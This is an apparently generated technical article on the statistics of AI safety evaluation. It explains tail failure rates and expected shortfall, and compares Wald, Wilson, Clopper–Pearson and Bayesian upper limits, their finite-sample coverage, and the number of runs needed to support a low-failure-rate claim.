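# Finite-sample validity of tail-risk intervals in safety evaluation

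## Tail failure rates, expected shortfall and what an interval guarantees

A tail-risk interval is a range, computed from a limited number of trial runs, that is meant to contain the true frequency or severity of a system's worst failures. The interval is valid in finite samples if it contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level at the number of runs actually made, not just as the number of runs approaches infinity. This distinction, which comes from mathematical statistics, matters for the safety evaluation of AI systems because severe failures are usually rare. A developer may run an AI agent a thousand times, see one disaster or none, and still have to state how large the risk could be.

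### Two ways to measure the tail

In an evaluation of this kind, a human reviewer, an automatic check or another model gives each run a numerical score called the *loss*, $L$, which is higher for more harmful runs. The simplest summary of the worst outcomes is the *tail failure rate*, $p$, the probability that the loss reaches a severity fixed in advance. Every run that reaches this severity counts equally, so a run in which an agent deletes one file it should have kept may add as much to the rate as a run in which an agent wipes a company's backups.

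Other measures start from a share of runs instead of a severity. The tester picks a *tail fraction* $\beta$, such as 0.05 for the worst 5% of outcomes. The *tail threshold*, called value at risk in finance, is the loss at which that worst share begins, or formally the smallest $t$ for which $P(L \le t) \ge 1-\beta$. *Expected shortfall* (ES), also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes.

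Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, distinguish the tail threshold, which is the smallest loss among the worst cases, from expected shortfall, which is the expected loss in those cases. The largest loss can grow tenfold without changing the threshold. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, consider this a fault because the threshold can miss large risks beyond it, but also a merit because it makes the threshold easier to estimate. Expected shortfall is harder to estimate because it depends on the part of the distribution with the least data.

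Both measures come from finance and are now used in work on AI. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses them to describe losses in workflows where an AI system replaces one component. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses expected shortfall over the worst 5% as its main safety statistic for eleven language models. Three models, two of which were also among the eleven tested, scored the answers to 901 prompts for social harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average loss than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher expected shortfall (3.782 against 3.499). The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, however, so the gap in expected shortfall could be noise. Abhishek and colleagues computed intervals for this reason and could not tell some neighbouring models apart.

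### The minimisation formula

Most of the theory of expected shortfall rests on one formula, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(L)=\min_{t}\left[\,t+\frac{E(L-t)_+}{\beta}\,\right]$$

Here $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it does not. Raising $t$ slightly adds the increase to the first term and subtracts $P(L>t)/\beta$ times the increase from the second. The total therefore falls while more than a share $\beta$ of runs lies above $t$ and rises once less than that share does, so the minimum is at the tail threshold. There the bracket equals the threshold plus the average excess over it across the worst $\beta$ of runs, which is the average loss in those runs.

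Every $t$ gives a bracket at least as large as the true expected shortfall, so a wrong guess at the threshold errs on the cautious side. This holds as long as the expectation inside the bracket is the true one and not an estimate. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that the formula also stays valid for distributions with jumps, which are common in safety scores because graders use only a few severity levels.

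### A running example

Suppose a tester runs an agent 1,000 times, independently and under the same conditions. Each run has probability 0.90 of causing no harm (loss 0), 0.098 of causing a minor harm (loss 0.2) and 0.002 of causing a severe harm (loss 1). If the tester sets the threshold for a severe failure at a loss of 1, the tail failure rate is 0.002. The average loss is 0.0216.

For the worst 5%, the tail threshold is 0.2: losses of zero account for only 90% of runs, while losses of 0.2 or less account for 99.8%. At $t = 0.2$ only a severe run exceeds the threshold, by 0.8, and the formula gives

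$$0.2+\frac{0.002\times 0.8}{0.05}=0.232.$$

Direct averaging gives the same answer. The worst 5% of runs are the severe ones, which make up 0.2% of all runs, and enough minor ones to fill the other 4.8%, so the average is $(0.002\times 1+0.048\times 0.2)/0.05 = 0.232$.

Averaging all losses at or above the threshold gives 0.216, which is not the expected shortfall. Minor harms occur in 9.8% of runs, but the tail has room for only 4.8%, so this average covers the worst 10% of runs. Averaging only the losses strictly above the threshold gives 1. Sarykalin and colleagues stress that neither average is expected shortfall in general, because the correct average must split the group of runs exactly at the threshold. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the average of losses at or beyond the threshold never exceeds expected shortfall and can fall below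 it. Abhishek and colleagues use that average as their definition. This makes no difference when scores vary continuously, but it understates the risk on a coarse severity scale.

The example also shows that expected shortfall can change little when severe failures become more common. If the severe-failure rate doubled to 0.004, with correspondingly fewer minor harms, expected shortfall would rise only from 0.232 to 0.264, because minor harms would still make up most of the worst 5% of runs. A tester who cares mainly about severe failures needs either the severe-failure rate as well or a much smaller $\beta$.

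### When the loss is only pass or fail

Many evaluations record nothing but whether a run failed. The loss is then 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and expected shortfall collapses into the failure rate. For $t$ between 0 and 1 the bracket in the formula equals $t + p(1-t)/\beta$, which is a straight line in $t$, so its lowest point lies at one end. The end $t=0$ gives $p/\beta$ and the end $t=1$ gives 1. Values of $t$ outside that range only make the bracket larger. Hence

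$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta=\min\left(1,\;p/\beta\right).$$

Acerbi and Tasche work out the same case for a bond that loses a fixed amount when its issuer defaults. With $p=0.002$ and $\beta=0.05$, expected shortfall is 0.04, which is twenty times the failure rate. Multiplying an upper limit on the failure rate by twenty likewise gives an upper limit on expected shortfall. Once $p$ reaches $\beta$, expected shortfall stays at 1, so it can't distinguish a system that fails in 5% of runs from one that always fails. Expected shortfall therefore adds information beyond the failure rate only when the scores grade severity instead of just recording pass or fail.

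### Coverage and the one-sided limit

The tester doesn't know the severe-failure rate of 0.002 or the true expected shortfall of 0.232, and has only the 1,000 runs. Those runs contain two severe failures on average, and none with probability $0.998^{1000}\approx 0.135$. The *expected tail count*, $n\beta$, is 50, so an estimate of expected shortfall averages about 50 losses, of which 48 are minor on average. In the 13.5% of tests with no severe failure, the worst 50 losses will almost certainly all equal 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.2 and no evidence that the true value is 0.232.

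An interval is supposed to allow for this kind of luck. Its *coverage* is the probability, over repetitions of the whole test, that it contains the true value. The true value stays fixed, but the interval changes because each repetition produces different runs. Actual coverage can differ from the stated level. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy they knew and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem's (CLT) bell-curve approximation, contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is small on average, but the average is over true accuracies drawn evenly between 0 and 1, few of which lie near the ends of the scale, where safety evaluators hope to find failure rates.

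A safety claim needs protection only against underestimating the risk, which may let a dangerous system reach users, whereas a limit that is too high loses the developer time and money. The claim should therefore rest on an *upper confidence limit*, a number $U$ computed from the test that lies at or above the true risk with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A two-sided 95% interval is a poor substitute because it limits misses to at most 5% of tests without limiting how many fall on each side, so in every miss the interval may lie below the true risk.

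If a loss cannot exceed 1, a tester can guarantee coverage by always reporting $U=1$, but that limit is uninformative. Statisticians call a limit *conservative* when its coverage exceeds the stated level. The practical problem is to make the limit as low as possible while keeping the guarantee.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A "95%" interval can mean three different things, and *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) defines all three. Let $\theta(P)$ be the true risk when losses follow the distribution $P$, let $U_n$ be the upper limit of the interval computed from $n$ runs, and let $\mathcal P$ be the class of distributions the tester is willing to consider, for example all distributions of a loss between 0 and 1.

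*Pointwise asymptotic* coverage means that for each fixed $P$ in the class, taken separately,

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,P\big(\theta(P)\le U_n\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

*Uniform asymptotic* coverage looks at the least favourable distribution for each $n$ before letting $n$ grow:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\,P\big(\theta(P)\le U_n\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

*Finite-sample* coverage drops the limit and makes the statement at the actual $n$:

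$$\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\,P\big(\theta(P)\le U_n\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Under the pointwise guarantee, every distribution has some sample size beyond which coverage is close to 95%, but these sizes may have no upper bound across distributions. The tester would have to know the true distribution to know whether 1,000 runs are enough. Under uniform coverage, one sample size is enough for every distribution in the class. *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) uses the established term *honest* for intervals with uniform coverage and calls those without it dishonest.

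The textbook upper limit for a failure rate adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to the observed rate $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of failures in $n$ runs. For any fixed true rate $p$ above zero, its coverage tends to 95% as $n$ grows. But when a test produces no failures, the observed rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the upper limit is zero too. If $p$ is a small fraction of $1/n$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$, which is at least $1-np$ and so almost 1. Nearly every test of such a system gives an upper limit of zero, which is below the true rate, so coverage is almost zero. Increasing $n$ does not solve this, because for every $n$ there are smaller rates at which coverage is still almost zero.

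For 1,000 independent runs the arithmetic is as follows.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure | Actual coverage of the textbook "95%" upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 93.4% |
| 0.002 | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.00001 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

A failure rate of 0.00001 matters for an agent that will run millions of times, or for a failure that would be unacceptable even once. For some other harms, the rate is harmless and an upper limit of zero is nearly right. The error is larger in the row for 0.002, the rate in the running example, where more than one test in eight would give an upper limit of zero for a system that fails severely once in 500 runs.

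Coverage also does not improve steadily with more runs. At the same rate of 0.002, raising the number of runs from 1,000 to 1,500 lowers the coverage of the textbook limit from 86.5% to about 80%, because a test with exactly one failure now also produces a limit below the true rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this kind of erratic behaviour in the textbook interval is far more persistent than statisticians had realised, and that the usual rules of thumb for when the interval is safe are unreliable.

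If the tester assumes that the failure rate lies between 1% and 99%, the coverage of the textbook limit tends to 95% uniformly over that range as the sample grows. But that assumption defeats the purpose of a safety test, since the developer hopes to show that the failure rate is very low.

Even uniform coverage is a guarantee about a limit, so coverage could still be 80% at the sample size in hand. *Can we have it all?* (2025) describes it as arguably the more reliable of the two asymptotic guarantees and proves that a method with uniform asymptotic coverage can always be turned into one with finite-sample coverage. The proof establishes that a conversion exists, but to carry it out a tester needs to know how far coverage can fall below its target at each $n$, which the asymptotic guarantee does not specify. Only the finite-sample guarantee applies directly to the test that took place, and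 it requires that the runs be independent and that the true distribution belong to the stated class.

### What 95% confidence does not mean

Suppose a tester reports a 95% upper limit of 0.004 on an agent's severe-failure rate, and the limit has finite-sample validity. This means that the procedure produces a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, not that this agent's rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.004. The procedure's success rate may not hold among the systems that pass. If a laboratory tests 100 agents whose failure rates all exceed 0.004, a valid limit will fall below 0.004 for at most five of them on average. Those agents pass the test, although all of them are unsafe by the laboratory's standard. The probability that a system is safe, given that it passed, depends on what kinds of system are tested, which a confidence limit does not take into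 account.

A *credible interval*, from Bayesian statistics, does give the probability that the tested system's failure rate $p$ lies within it. The tester chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution for $p$ before the test, and updates it with the data. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. After 1,000 runs without a failure, this distribution gives a 95% probability that $p$ is below about 0.003.

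The drawback is that the limit depends on the prior. A more optimistic tester might start from a prior equivalent to 10,000 imaginary runs without a failure. The same 1,000 real runs would then give a limit of about 0.00027, eleven times lower. Both limits are correct given their priors, and with so few failures the test provides little evidence about which prior was reasonable.

A credible interval also isn't generally guaranteed to reach its stated coverage at each true rate. If systems' true rates were drawn from the prior, a 95% credible interval would contain the true rate in 95% of cases on average, with overcoverage at some rates offsetting undercoverage at others. Bayesian intervals did well in the simulation of independent questions by Bowyer and colleagues, but the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution used as the prior, which is the most favourable condition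 for such an interval. They also varied that distribution in further experiments. A release decision depends on how the limit behaves at the failure rate of the one system under test.

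## Setting an upper limit on a tail failure rate

The textbook upper limit breaks down when failures are rare, so an evaluator needs a better way to turn $k$ failures in $n$ runs into an upper limit on the failure rate $p$. Three replacements are common. The Wilson limit repairs the normal approximation, the Clopper–Pearson limit avoids it, and a Bayesian limit comes from a Beta distribution. All of them start from the same model. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the number of failures $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

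$$P_p(X=i)=\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out that estimating a binomial proportion is unusual in statistics because an analyst can often be sure that the model describes the data accurately. The analyst can then calculate coverage from the binomial formula, without simulation.

### The formulas

Statisticians call the textbook limit the *Wald limit*. With observed rate $\hat p=k/n$, it is

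$$U=\hat p+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $z=1.645$ for a one-sided 95% limit. The observed rate enters twice, once as the estimate and once in the margin of error. A lucky test therefore lowers both.

Wilson's method, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate value of $p$ instead of from $\hat p$. A candidate stays in play as long as the observed rate is no more than $z$ of its standard errors below it. The largest such candidate is the upper limit, and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

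$$U=\frac{k+z^2/2+z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

With no failures this equals $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or about $2.71/n$ at 95% confidence, so it doesn't collapse to zero as the Wald limit does.

The *Clopper–Pearson limit*, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself. It is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

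Failure rates above the upper limit would make so few failures even less likely, so the method rules them out. As Thulin notes, the limit is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which standard statistical software computes.

The guarantee holds at every $n$. The limit $U(k)$ rises with $k$, so it is below the true rate $p$ only when there are at most some number $m$ of failures. If the failure rate were $U(m)$, the probability of $m$ or fewer failures would be $\delta$ by construction. The true rate is higher than $U(m)$, which makes $m$ or fewer failures less likely, so the limit is too low with probability less than $\delta$.

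The Bayesian limit with a uniform prior is almost the same as the Clopper–Pearson limit. Its Beta distribution has parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, while the Clopper–Pearson formula uses $k+1$ and $n-k$. The uniform-prior limit for $k$ failures in $n$ runs is therefore exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit after one additional run without a failure.

Another common choice is the *Jeffreys prior*, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It gives a Beta distribution with parameters $k+\tfrac12$ and $n-k+\tfrac12$. The one-sided 95% limits for 1,000 runs are as follows.

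| Failures | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta, uniform prior | Beta, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 0.0060 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0055 |
| 5 | 0.0087 | 0.0102 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 | 0.0098 |

The true severe-failure rate in the running example is 0.002. In the 13.5% of tests with no severe failures, the Jeffreys upper limit is 0.0019, which is below the true rate. For this agent, the Jeffreys limit therefore covers the true rate in 86.5% of tests, no more often than the Wald limit does.

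### No failures at all

When a test produces no failures, the Clopper–Pearson sum has a single term. Setting $(1-U)^n=\delta$ gives

$$U=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

For large $n$ this is close to $-\ln(\delta)/n$. Since $-\ln 0.05=2.996$, the 95% limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The exact limit is always slightly below $3/n$, so the rule is conservative. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

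The rule became known through medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. *The First Positive* (2022) cites the finding that the rule agrees with the exact limit to the nearest percentage point when there are more than 30 patients.

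Evaluators of AI systems now use the exact version. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes an evaluation protocol, checked its evaluator for false detections on 20 components in a control condition. It found none, which gives an upper limit of 0.139 on the false-detection rate. This is below the protocol's tolerance of 0.20, so the evaluator passed, but the data are still compatible with a false-detection rate of one in eight.

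Red-team test suites, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, are larger but still small for measuring rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts give a 95% upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest suite it reviews has 2,100 prompts, for which zero harmful answers would give a limit of 0.14%. The paper also calculates that a model that answers one in 1,000 prompts harmfully has a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark.

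Even a small upper limit may include failure rates with very different practical consequences. *The First Positive* considers a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 trials, which gives an upper limit of 3/13,000 on the false-positive rate. The condition is so rare that only 1.7% of positive results would be correct if the false-positive rate were at this limit, compared with all of them if it were zero. An AI developer faces a similar problem with an agent that will run millions of times, because a limit of 3/13,000 would allow about 230 failures per million runs.

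Testers can also mistake which limit their software has computed. The usual Clopper–Pearson function returns a two-sided interval, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval after a clean test is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$. That is a valid one-sided limit at 97.5% confidence, which is more confidence than a 95% claim requires. The lower end is zero, so a clean test gives no evidence that the failure can happen. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a major limitation of the method, because its goals also include a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer.

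### Working out the coverage

The coverage of any of these limits at a given true rate is one minus the total binomial probability of the values of $k$ for which the limit falls below that rate.

Take 300 runs and a true failure rate of 1%. The Wald limit is 0 with no failures, 0.88% with one and 1.44% with two. It is too low when $k$ is 0 or 1, and those results have probabilities

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049\qquad\text{and}\qquad 300\times 0.01\times 0.99^{299}\approx 0.149.$$

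The "95%" Wald limit therefore covers the true rate in only 80.2% of tests. The Wilson limit is 0.894% with no failures and 1.48% with one; the corresponding Clopper–Pearson limits are 0.994% and 1.57%. Both methods give a limit below the true rate only when $k=0$, so they cover it in 95.1% of tests.

The two methods' coverage differs at slightly lower true rates. At a true rate of 0.9%, the probability of a clean test is 6.6%. The Wilson limit for a clean test is still just below the true rate, so its coverage falls to 93.4%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is now above the true rate whatever the test result, so its coverage is 100%.

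| True failure rate, 300 runs | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta, uniform prior | Beta, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 0.9% | 75.3% | 93.4% | 100% | 100% | 93.4% |
| 0.7% | 87.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |

The uniform-prior limit isn't strictly valid, because it is calculated as if 300 runs were 301. But for failure rates below 1%, its coverage can fall short of 95% by only about 0.05 percentage points. The Jeffreys limit's coverage can drop to about 85%. Brown and colleagues, who recommend the two-sided Jeffreys interval, noticed the same weakness when the failure rate is near zero. Their modified version uses the Clopper–Pearson value as the upper end when a test has no failures, which removes the problem in the case where a safety evaluator would encounter it.

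### Why more runs may not help

A tester might expect the Wald limit to work with tens of thousands of runs. Whether it does depends on the expected number of failures, $np$. When $n$ is large and $p$ is small, the binomial distribution is close to a Poisson distribution with mean $np$:

$$P(X=i)\approx e^{-np}\frac{(np)^i}{i!}.$$

Here $n$ and $p$ appear only as the product $np$. The same is true of the Wald limit's coverage, since for small $p$ the limit is approximately $(k+1.645\sqrt{k})/n$. With 30,000 runs and a true rate of 0.01%, $np$ is 3, just as it was with 300 runs at 1%, and the Wald limit covers the true rate 80.1% of the time. A hundred times as many runs does not improve the approximation because the failure is also a hundred times rarer.

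The normal approximation needs many expected failures because a Poisson distribution with a small mean is skewed and has only a few likely values. The skewness affects one-sided limits most because they can't partly offset excess misses on one side with fewer misses on the other, as two-sided intervals can. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) gives this skewness as the reason good one-sided intervals can be even harder to construct.

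The small number of possible values explains the erratic coverage of binomial intervals. Brown and colleagues computed the coverage of the two-sided 95% Wald interval at a true rate of 0.005. Coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 runs, then drops to 79.2% at 592 because the interval's upper end is now below the true rate in tests with exactly one failure, which are about 15% of the total. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 runs and falls to 85.2% at 954, when the same happens in tests with two failures. The first drop comes at $np=2.96$, so for a failure a hundred times rarer it would come at about 59,200 runs.

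Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when $np$ is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that the tester cannot check this condition because $p$ is unknown. They also prove that, however large $n$ is, the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval can be as low as 87.5% when $np$ is at least 5, and as low as 92.6% when it is at least 10. For the one-sided limit, coverage just above $np=10$ is about 87%.

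### The independent-questions experiment

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods in the simulation mentioned earlier. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests, and they repeated the procedure five times with new random seeds. Each answer was right or wrong independently of the others. For each test, they built two-sided intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

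They tried the Wald interval, the bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and a Beta interval with a uniform prior. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed answers, here 10,000 times, and uses the spread of the resulting averages as the interval. Like the Wald interval, it fails on a clean test because the answers are all identical, so the resampled averages have no spread.

The Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the truth too rarely. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval had 92.5% coverage, about what one would expect if it extended 1.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. For any coverage the Wald and bootstrap intervals achieved, another method achieved it with a narrower interval. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage even in small tests. The Clopper–Pearson interval kept its coverage guarantee but was wider than necessary on average, so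 Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

This advice is sensible for ordinary accuracy tests, where the tester wants to know roughly how good a model is and an interval that is too wide hides real differences between models. But the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures, since only about one in 100 of the simulated accuracies exceeds 99%. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution to make high or low accuracies more likely, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the truth at least as often as the Wald interval, but matching the Wald interval is a weak standard for a safety claim.

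Their paper accepts the Wald interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions but does not give a sample size at which the interval becomes reliable. This caution is justified, since 30,000 runs were not enough in the example above.

### Narrow limits or guaranteed ones

Brown and colleagues reach a similar recommendation and call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. One of their measures, the average distance between actual and stated coverage, treats 97% and 93% coverage as equally bad for a 95% interval. In a comment published with the paper, Corcoran and Mehta reject the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little. Casella argues in another comment that a stated coverage of 95% should mean 95%.

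The critics' definition of a confidence interval is the traditional one. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, state that an interval's coverage traditionally has to reach the stated level at every value of the parameter. Thulin adds that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals. For a release decision, it matters more that understating the risk endangers users, whereas overstating it only means more runs for the developer.

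The exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit is only slightly more demanding for the developer. After a test with no failures, it is about $3/n$, roughly a tenth higher than Wilson's limit of about $2.71/n$. To show a failure rate below 1% with no failures, a developer needs 299 runs with the exact limit and 268 with Wilson's. Stopping at 268 saves 31 runs, but it raises the chance of clearing a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% from at most 5% to 6.8%.

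At 95% confidence, this difference is arguably harmless, because the coverage of the Wilson upper limit for rare failures never falls below about 93.3%. Brown and colleagues report coverage as low as 83.8% for the two-sided Wilson interval, but the lowest values come from its lower end, where the interval overstates the risk, so an evaluator who needs only an upper limit can ignore them.

But Wilson's good performance depends on the confidence level. For a test with no failures, its upper limit is about $z^2/n$, whereas the exact one is about $-\ln(\delta)/n$. These numerators happen to be close at 95% confidence, at 2.71 and 3.00. At 90% they are 1.64 and 2.30, and the coverage of the Wilson limit can fall to about 81%. At 99%, the level most suited to a severe harm, they are 5.41 and 4.61, so a tester who chose Wilson for its narrower limit would get a wider one.

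The Clopper–Pearson limit is the lowest upper limit that guarantees coverage of at least $1-\delta$ and never falls when the number of failures rises. To see why, suppose another limit also never falls when failures rise, but is below the Clopper–Pearson limit for some number of failures $m$. Choose a true failure rate between the two limits at $m$. Because this rate is below the Clopper–Pearson limit, the probability of $m$ or fewer failures is above $\delta$. The proposed limit is below the true rate for all of those results, so its coverage is below $1-\delta$. A tester can keep the guarantee with a limit below Clopper–Pearson only by accepting a rule under which additional failures can make a system look safer.

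The same reasoning explains the 100% coverage in the table. If a system would have no failures in more than 5% of tests, a valid 95% upper limit for a test with no failures must be at least as high as the system's true failure rate. Tests with failures give higher limits, so the limit covers the true rate every time. The excess coverage comes from the small number of possible results, and only adding random noise to the limit could remove it.

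Two-sided intervals leave more room for improvement. Brown and colleagues mention exact intervals shorter than Clopper–Pearson. Corcoran and Mehta found that one of them, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, was on average shorter than Wilson's at 25 observations when the true rate was below 0.1. Thulin warns that the 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval need not lie inside the 95% one.

A more serious objection to the guaranteed limit comes from Bayesian statistics. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that cautious upper limits can backfire in further calculations. Suppose a new system has had no failures in 300 runs, and the system it would replace has failed 150 times in 30,000 runs. The new system's upper limit is 1% and the old one's is below 0.6%. A decision-maker who treats these limits as the expected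 failure rates would keep the old system, although there is no evidence in the data that the new one is worse. Comparing the two systems requires a probability for each possible failure rate, which a confidence limit does not provide.

The paper recommends a prior that reflects real knowledge, because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. For the 1,000 clean runs above, the uniform prior gives a limit of 0.0030 and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.0019. If the tolerance were 0.002, the choice between them would decide whether the system passed. A developer may well use an informative prior to choose between systems or to plan the next test, but the Clopper–Pearson limit is better for a claim that has to convince someone who doesn't share that prior.

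### How many runs a claim needs

Turning the zero-failure formula around gives the number of runs needed to show that the failure rate is below a tolerance $p_0$:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

If the plan allows one or two failures, the tester does the same calculation with the full Clopper–Pearson sum. To get a 95% upper limit below the tolerance, the tester needs at least the following numbers of independent runs.

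| Failures allowed | To show $p<1\%$ | To show $p<0.1\%$ | To show $p<0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

Reducing the tolerated failure rate tenfold requires about ten times as many runs. Allowing one failure makes a safe system more likely to pass, and each additional failure allowed adds fewer runs than the zero-failure test requires. Raising the confidence level also adds fewer runs than lowering the tolerated rate. For a rate of 0.1%, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a requirement of about 4,600 prompts without a failure at 99% confidence, roughly 50% more than at 95%.

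Loose tolerances are much easier to meet. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson limit to decide when a simpler model may replace a more complex one, with a tolerance of 20% and 90% confidence. Ten unsafe cases in 100 give an upper limit of 15%, so the simpler model qualifies. With a tolerance of 5%, 45 cases with none unsafe would be enough. Tolerances this loose suit harms that an operator can absorb, but they are too loose for harms such as an agent wiping a company's backups.

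The tester must choose a row of the table before the test begins. Suppose a developer plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 runs, hoping for no more failures. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 runs and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 473. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6%, although each row of the table used alone keeps that chance below 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the figure of 2,995 for a detector that should almost never flag human writing as machine-made, requires a fixed sample size for this reason. A developer who wants to check results during the test needs a sequential method, which allows for repeated checks.

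The runs counted in the table must also be independent and made under the conditions the claim covers. According to the detector paper, documents by the same author or from related prompts can break the binomial model. Clustered test questions can break it too. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* limits its result to the kinds of component it sampled. Similarly, 2,995 runs on office tasks without a failure put no upper limit on how often an agent fails when it administers a server.

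## Large-sample intervals for expected shortfall

The number of failures in a set of independent runs follows a binomial distribution, so a tester can compute an exact limit on the failure rate. Estimates of expected shortfall (ES) have no such universal distribution, because they depend on the size of the worst losses as well as their number. Most analysts therefore use a normal approximation or a bootstrap. Both methods become accurate as the number of runs grows, but neither guarantees coverage for the number of runs actually made.

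### The estimate and its standard error

The *plug-in estimate* of expected shortfall is the average of the worst $n\beta$ losses in the test. With 1,000 runs and $\beta=0.05$, it is the average of the 50 largest losses. If $n\beta$ isn't a whole number, the smallest loss included gets a fractional weight. The minimisation formula gives the same estimate if the tester replaces the expectation inside the bracket with the average over the runs.

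For large $n$ the estimate is approximately normal around the true value, with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{ES}})\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L\mid\text{tail})+(1-\beta)(\mathrm{ES}-q)^2}{n\beta},$$

where $q$ is the tail threshold and "tail" means the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, gave actuaries a simple large-sample formula for this variance (CTE, conditional tail expectation, is the actuarial name for expected shortfall). Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove a central limit theorem whose variance expands to the expression above.

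The term $\mathrm{Var}(L\mid\text{tail})$ measures how much losses differ within the tail. If every test contained exactly $n\beta$ runs from the tail, the estimate would be an ordinary average of $n\beta$ values, and its variance would be only this term divided by $n\beta$.

But the number of runs beyond the true threshold varies from test to test, with variance $n\beta(1-\beta)$. Each extra run beyond it replaces a loss near the threshold with one that is higher by $\mathrm{ES}-q$ on average, which raises the estimate by $(\mathrm{ES}-q)/(n\beta)$. Squaring this increase and multiplying by the variance gives the remaining part of the formula, $(1-\beta)(\mathrm{ES}-q)^2/(n\beta)$.

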